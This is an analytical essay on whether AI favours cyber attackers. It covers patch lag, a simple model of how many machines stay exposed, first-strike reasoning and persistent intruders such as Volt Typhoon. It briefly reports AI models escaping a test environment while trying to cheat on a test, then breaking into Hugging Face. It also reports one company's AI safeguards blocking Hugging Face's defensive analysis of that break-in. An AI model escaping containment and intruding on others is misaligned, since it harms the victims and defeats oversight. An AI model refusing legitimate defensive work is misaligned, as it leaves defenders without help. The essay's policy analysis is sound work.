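Ukraine's success is therefore good evidence that data and ordinary computers can be protected without waiting for patches, but much weaker evidence that plants and weapons can. In 2022, Russia's hackers lacked AI that could find and exploit thousands of flaws. Ukraine could also send its data to friendly countries with help from the world's largest cloud companies. If the United States were the leading state, its rival could not safely use those companies and would have to build its own data centers before a crisis.

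## Strategic arguments about a trailing state under attack

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected cyberattacks to be decisive in the war, but they played a modest part. One reason, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025) from the Washington think tank CNAS, is that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to time with a military campaign. AI that could run a whole attack by itself might remove that limit. Strategists disagree about how much an attacker would gain, partly because they disagree about how much slow patching matters.

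### Does AI favor the attacker?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that slow patching, which they call "patch lag", favors attackers of infrastructure. They write that critical systems, unlike the Chrome browser, can stay unpatched for years or even decades.

The passage is about terrorists and supports the paper's case for keeping the most dangerous AI out of their hands. Slow patching helps a government planning a disarming first strike less than it helps a terrorist group, because the government has to hit nearly all of a particular set of targets, while the group can pick whichever water plant has the weakest defenses.

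Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the patching model with Jackson, doubts that AI will favor the same side in every case. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI would change nine common arguments for attackers, nine for defenders and 48 general claims about cyber conflict. He thinks greater speed may help defenders more, because attackers are already fast while defenders have plenty of room to improve, especially in installing patches. But where bureaucracy sets the defender's pace, he expects faster technology to help the attacker. Defenders would also struggle if AI found many flaws that are hard to patch, such as those in hardware. Overall, he considers it far from clear that AI would let attackers dominate.

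One of his examples bears on whether a trailing state that catches up would find the same flaws as its rival. A strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a much weaker offensive AI finds a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. If each weakness the attacker finds has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being one the defender fixed, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the stronger AI always finds everything the weaker one does, that chance is zero.

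Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He thinks AI is bad at deceiving people and staying hidden, which attackers need to do, but good at spotting unusual activity in large amounts of data, which defenders need to do. He calls this the "automation gap" and expects it to widen as the stakes rise, because the most important targets have the most data and the best defenses. AI would therefore make the least difference when one well-resourced state attacks another. In a 2025 campaign, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets, and most of the attacks failed.

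The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* gives a later example. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face quickly detected them with the help of its own AI agents. This is weak evidence that a careful government's attack would be detected as quickly, since the models were trying to cheat on a test and may have had no reason to hide.

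Part of Maschmeyer's case also became outdated quickly. He wrote in April 2026 that AI became less useful as tasks moved from finding flaws to writing exploits. By July, the leading American models could exploit about 20 of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run their own code, in government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The models also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network six or seven times out of ten. That network had weak defenses, so the tests show that AI can break in, but not that it can avoid an alert defender.

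Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on faster patching, and he accepts that attackers may still win if bureaucracy and divided responsibility keep it slow. He therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than it seems, at least about machines like the valve controller.

The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term, because defensive work such as patching is harder to speed up than an attack. They think defenders could later gain a lasting advantage because they can see inside their own networks. Maschmeyer likewise expects a short period in which attackers exploit defenders who are slow to adopt AI. A trailing state could be in danger during that period even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, and the length of the period would depend heavily on how long it takes to patch the state's machines.

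### How much of a state would stay exposed

Suppose half of a trailing state's critical machines are ordinary computers that wait 30 days on average for a released patch. Another 30 percent are plant controllers that wait 365 days, and the remaining 20 percent are weapons and legacy systems that wait 1,000 days. Each machine has one flaw that the leading state already has an exploit for. On day zero, the trailing state has a patch for every flaw.

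If each group follows the exponential deployment curve that Lohn and Jackson used, the share of machines still exposed on day t is:

E(t) = 0.5 × exp(−t/30) + 0.3 × exp(−t/365) + 0.2 × exp(−t/1000)

| Day | Exposed at the normal pace | Exposed if every wait is five times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 37% |
| 90 | 44% | 21% |
| 180 | 35% | 11% |
| 365 | 25% | 3% |

By day 180, the state has patched almost all of its ordinary computers, but 35 percent of all its machines are still exposed. These are controllers (18 percent of all machines) and weapons and legacy systems (17 percent). An official who looked only at office computers would wrongly think patching was finished.

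Getting capable AI earlier brings day zero forward, but patching still takes just as long. If the state had started six months sooner, it would be on day 360 instead of day 180, with 25 percent of machines exposed instead of 35. Patching five times faster would help much more, cutting the share on day 180 to 11 percent. At the normal pace, reaching that level would take 900 days, so the state would have to start about two years sooner. An earlier start helps most when an attack comes soon after day zero, because the first 90 days of patching remove more than half of the exposure.

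These results depend on the invented waiting times and on the assumption of one flaw per machine. With three flaws per machine, each patched at a separate time, 49 percent of machines would still have at least one open flaw on day 180. If engineers installed all three patches during the same outage, the figure would stay at 35 percent. Filters and isolation can be applied before a patch is installed, and if they reliably protected half of the exposed machines, about 18 percent would remain exposed.

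The calculation also counts every machine equally. The exposed 35 percent might include all of the country's air-defense radars, or it might be mostly pumps in small towns.

### From exposed machines to a disarmed state

An attacker with an exploit for an unpatched machine must also be able to reach the machine, know what it does and what will happen if it fails, and make it fail at the right moment. For a disarming first strike, the attacker must do this to many targets at once.

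Lohn notes that leaders hesitate to rely on cyberattacks for important operations because their effects are so uncertain. AI could help attackers by making many more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. One success may be enough for sabotage, but a disarming strike can fail if a single target keeps working.

Suppose a state has ten separate forces that could retaliate, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, the attacker disables all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). To disable all ten with 90 percent confidence, the attacker needs about a 99 percent chance against each.

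The chances of disabling each force may not be independent. If all ten forces use the same radio, one exploit could disable them all, and the chance of complete success might be close to 90 percent. Standard equipment makes patches easier to test, as Lieutenant General Stanton wants for the Pentagon's networks, but it also lets one unpatched flaw do more damage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how much an attacker would have to gain before a nuclear first strike seemed worthwhile:

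V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from nuclear war if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize would have to be worth about 1,900 when π is 35 percent, nearly twice the damage from retaliation, but only about 120 when π is 90 percent. A moderate improvement in the reliability of each attack can therefore make a strike much more tempting, at least to a leader who reasons this way and trusts the estimates.

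The paper contrasts the formula with a race for artificial general intelligence, in which it assumes the winner would dominate completely and face no retaliation. Dominance of that kind would take far more than exploits for unpatched machines.

Nuclear forces may also depend less on patching than power grids do. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but they call it "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. They worry more about AI that finds hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers, or that enables a nearly perfect missile defense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could quickly destroy command centers or the nuclear weapons themselves. Patching would do little to stop most of these threats.

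A submarine on patrol has no ordinary internet connection, and cutting it off from headquarters may not disarm it. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed. But an attacker could have tampered with a submarine's software or parts while it was in port.

If AI found a serious weakness in such a force, repairing it could take a very long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next US missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. According to the paper, it is unclear whether any changes to present systems could protect them against weaknesses that AI finds. Strategic Command's 2022 debate over patching shows that parts of the American nuclear enterprise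 run on networks that need patches. How much a launch depends on those networks is secret, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate π.

States without nuclear weapons are more vulnerable. Their ability to retaliate may depend on a few air bases, which need fuel, power and working radars. If missiles are already on their way, disabling the radars for half an hour could be enough. For such a state, having 35 percent of its systems exposed could be decisive if these included the air defenses.

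A rival might also gain from the threat of an attack alone. Lohn suggests that defenders might shut down a service themselves if they came to believe they could not protect it. A government that disconnected its grid controls during a crisis would make them safer but might have to ration electricity.

Patching can also affect when a rival attacks. Lohn warns that a state whose exploits may soon stop working has a reason to use them early. In the invented example, exploits for ordinary computers lose most of their value within two months, so a leading state that relied on them would have a strong reason to attack early. Exploits for weapons and legacy systems would last for years, so slow patching leaves the trailing state exposed for longer but gives its rival less reason to rush. Maschmeyer sees a related risk from better detection, because attackers who expect to lose their methods after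 one use may put everything into a single huge attack that would be hard to control.

### Intruders who are already inside

A patch can keep new intruders out, but it does not remove someone who got in before the owner installed it. A well-documented example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that overlaps with what Dragos calls Voltzite. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA and the FBI, describes the group's typical intrusions.

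The hackers first study an organization's network and staff, then exploit a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or VPN server. Once inside, they obtain an administrator's password, often by exploiting another flaw, and use it to log in to the server that manages accounts across the network. They copy its database of scrambled passwords and probably work out the originals on their own computers. They can then log in much as employees do. They use tools that come with Windows, which avoids setting off antivirus software, and delete selected log entries.

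Patching the router at this point would not stop Volt Typhoon. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords up to date. Most of the intrusions were on office networks, but in one confirmed case the group had reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second.

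The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. The group took little interest in the data that spies usually steal. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes the group's assessed purpose as disrupting vital services during a conflict over Taiwan.

Volt Typhoon has been difficult to remove. Dragos reports that the group kept attacking utilities through 2025 and that many of the breaches may never be discovered (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). In October 2026, DiMolfetta reported that the group had built a new network to support its attacks after the United States disrupted an earlier one (*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026). According to Kapko, this network constantly switched between hacked devices, and the group used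 it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks (*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, 2026).

Salt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, was just as persistent. It was still inside American telephone companies about six months after officials began investigating, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

A leading state could use a year's head start in AI to plant similar footholds. If it had secretly gained lasting access to a tenth of the invented state's machines before day zero, and the intrusions were spread evenly, it could reach 42 percent of them on day 180 instead of 35 percent. If the invented state patched five times faster, the attacker could reach 20 percent instead of 11 percent. Faster patching could not bring the figure below 10 percent until someone found the intruders.

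AI may be well suited to finding intruders. Without stopping a plant, it can compare months of logins and flag an administrator who connects from two countries in an hour. But Volt Typhoon does very little once it has working passwords, so it leaves few traces. After finding an intruder, staff may have to change every password and rebuild servers, and repairing a compromised controller may have to wait for an outage, just as patching it would.

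### The leading state's own slow systems

Volt Typhoon's targets are in the United States, which is the leading state in many versions of the argument. Patches also take months or years to reach American plants, ships and agencies. A trailing China could therefore threaten to attack America's grid if its own were attacked.

This protects China only if it can exploit the flaws and reach the machines. It can clearly do both in ordinary networks. Coker's *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that China-linked hackers used a critical flaw called React2Shell within a day. Of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, 88 percent were attacked within 48 hours of disclosure. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that another China-linked group used AI agents against more than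 200 organizations, and confirms further activity inside nine of them. That is a low rate, though some successful intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

The AI gap matters more for unpublished flaws. In July 2026, the government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe also covered Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer was releasing the weights publicly. It failed to run its own code through any of the 41 Chrome flaws and completed the simulated attack on the company network in one of ten attempts. The Chinese government may have better tools than a public model, but even without them it could use known flaws and old footholds in machines that American owners have been slow to patch.

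However, footholds are an unreliable deterrent. Lohn notes that states keep their cyber capabilities secret, which makes it hard for a rival to know what to fear. If China revealed that it could black out a particular city, the utility could look for the intruders and remove them, but if China kept quiet, an American president might underestimate the threat. The United States could also use its better AI to hunt for footholds before a crisis, and a first strike might destroy the communications that Chinese hackers needed to trigger their attacks. The leading state's slow patching gives its rival some protection, but probably much less than a submarine at sea would.

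### Would China or Russia patch faster?

American patch records are a poor guide to how quickly Chinese or Russian power plants patch their systems, and what outsiders know about the two countries is mixed on whether they would be faster or slower.

The Chinese and Russian governments can give direct orders to many grid operators and arms makers. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report new flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, so officials may learn of a flaw before a patch exists. In an emergency, either government could quickly order outages for patching and waive approvals, though managers who fear punishment might falsely report that patches were installed.

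Russia and China are also replacing foreign software. A 2022 Russian decree banned state bodies from using foreign software on their most important infrastructure starting in January 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Beijing had told state companies in several industries to replace their foreign software by 2027. A domestic supplier would be easier to command than an American one and could not cut off updates under sanctions. American attackers might also find it harder to get copies of the software. But new programs bring new flaws, fewer outside researchers check them, and the changeover requires testing and downtime. Many domestic products are also built on open-source code, which American AI can search for flaws as easily as anyone else's AI can.

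Unlicensed software probably slows patching, since its users may turn off updates or be unable to get them. The industry group BSA estimated that unlicensed copies made up 66 percent of the software on personal computers in China in 2017, 62 percent in Russia, and only 15 percent in the United States. Those figures are old, come from a group that campaigns against piracy, and do not cover plant controllers.

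China's government takes the threat seriously. In September 2026, its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. The Chinese security company 360 had already announced its own AI for finding flaws and another for automating defense, according to *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”, and Yitianzhen* (Fadilpašić, 2026). These tools could bring day zero forward, but their launch does not show that Chinese plants install patches any faster.

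Given this uncertainty, a range of speeds is worth testing. On day 180, 44 percent of the invented state's machines would be exposed if every wait were twice as long, and 25 percent if every wait were half as long. In the faster case, nearly all the exposed machines would be controllers, weapons and legacy systems.

### Early access for allies

A leading state may have allies that trail it in AI and face the same attackers. It could let their defenders use its best AI before rivals have anything similar. If a rival caught up after 180 days, 35 percent of the invented state's machines would still be exposed to the flaws the AI had found, compared with all of them without the head start.

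Allies cannot count on keeping that access, and an ally under attack could not wait weeks to get it back. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners on June 26, and foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on July 1, with stricter safeguards.

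Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe built a rival system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries can afford to build their own frontier AI, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access and, as a backup, models that countries can run on their own computers.

Safeguards can hinder an ally's defensive work even when the ally has access to an AI model. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in by OpenAI's models, but the safeguards in Anthropic's models blocked the work, so Hugging Face's staff used Chinese models instead. Defenders who need to study an attack in an emergency would have to arrange permission beforehand.

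A small country whose only power company has two engineers might get little from better AI except a long list of flaws. Lending it engineers and test equipment to help install patches could help more than another six months of early access. American teams can also search an ally's networks for intruders, as they did in Ukraine, to deal with access that intruders keep after the flaws are patched.

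A leading state that helps its allies in this way may also help its rival. If an ally's engineers find a flaw in a widely used product and the maker releases a patch, Chinese and Russian owners can often install the patch too. Any exploit the leading state had built on the flaw would then start to become less useful. To keep the exploit, the leading state would have to leave its allies, and its own plants and ships, open to anyone else who found the same flaw.
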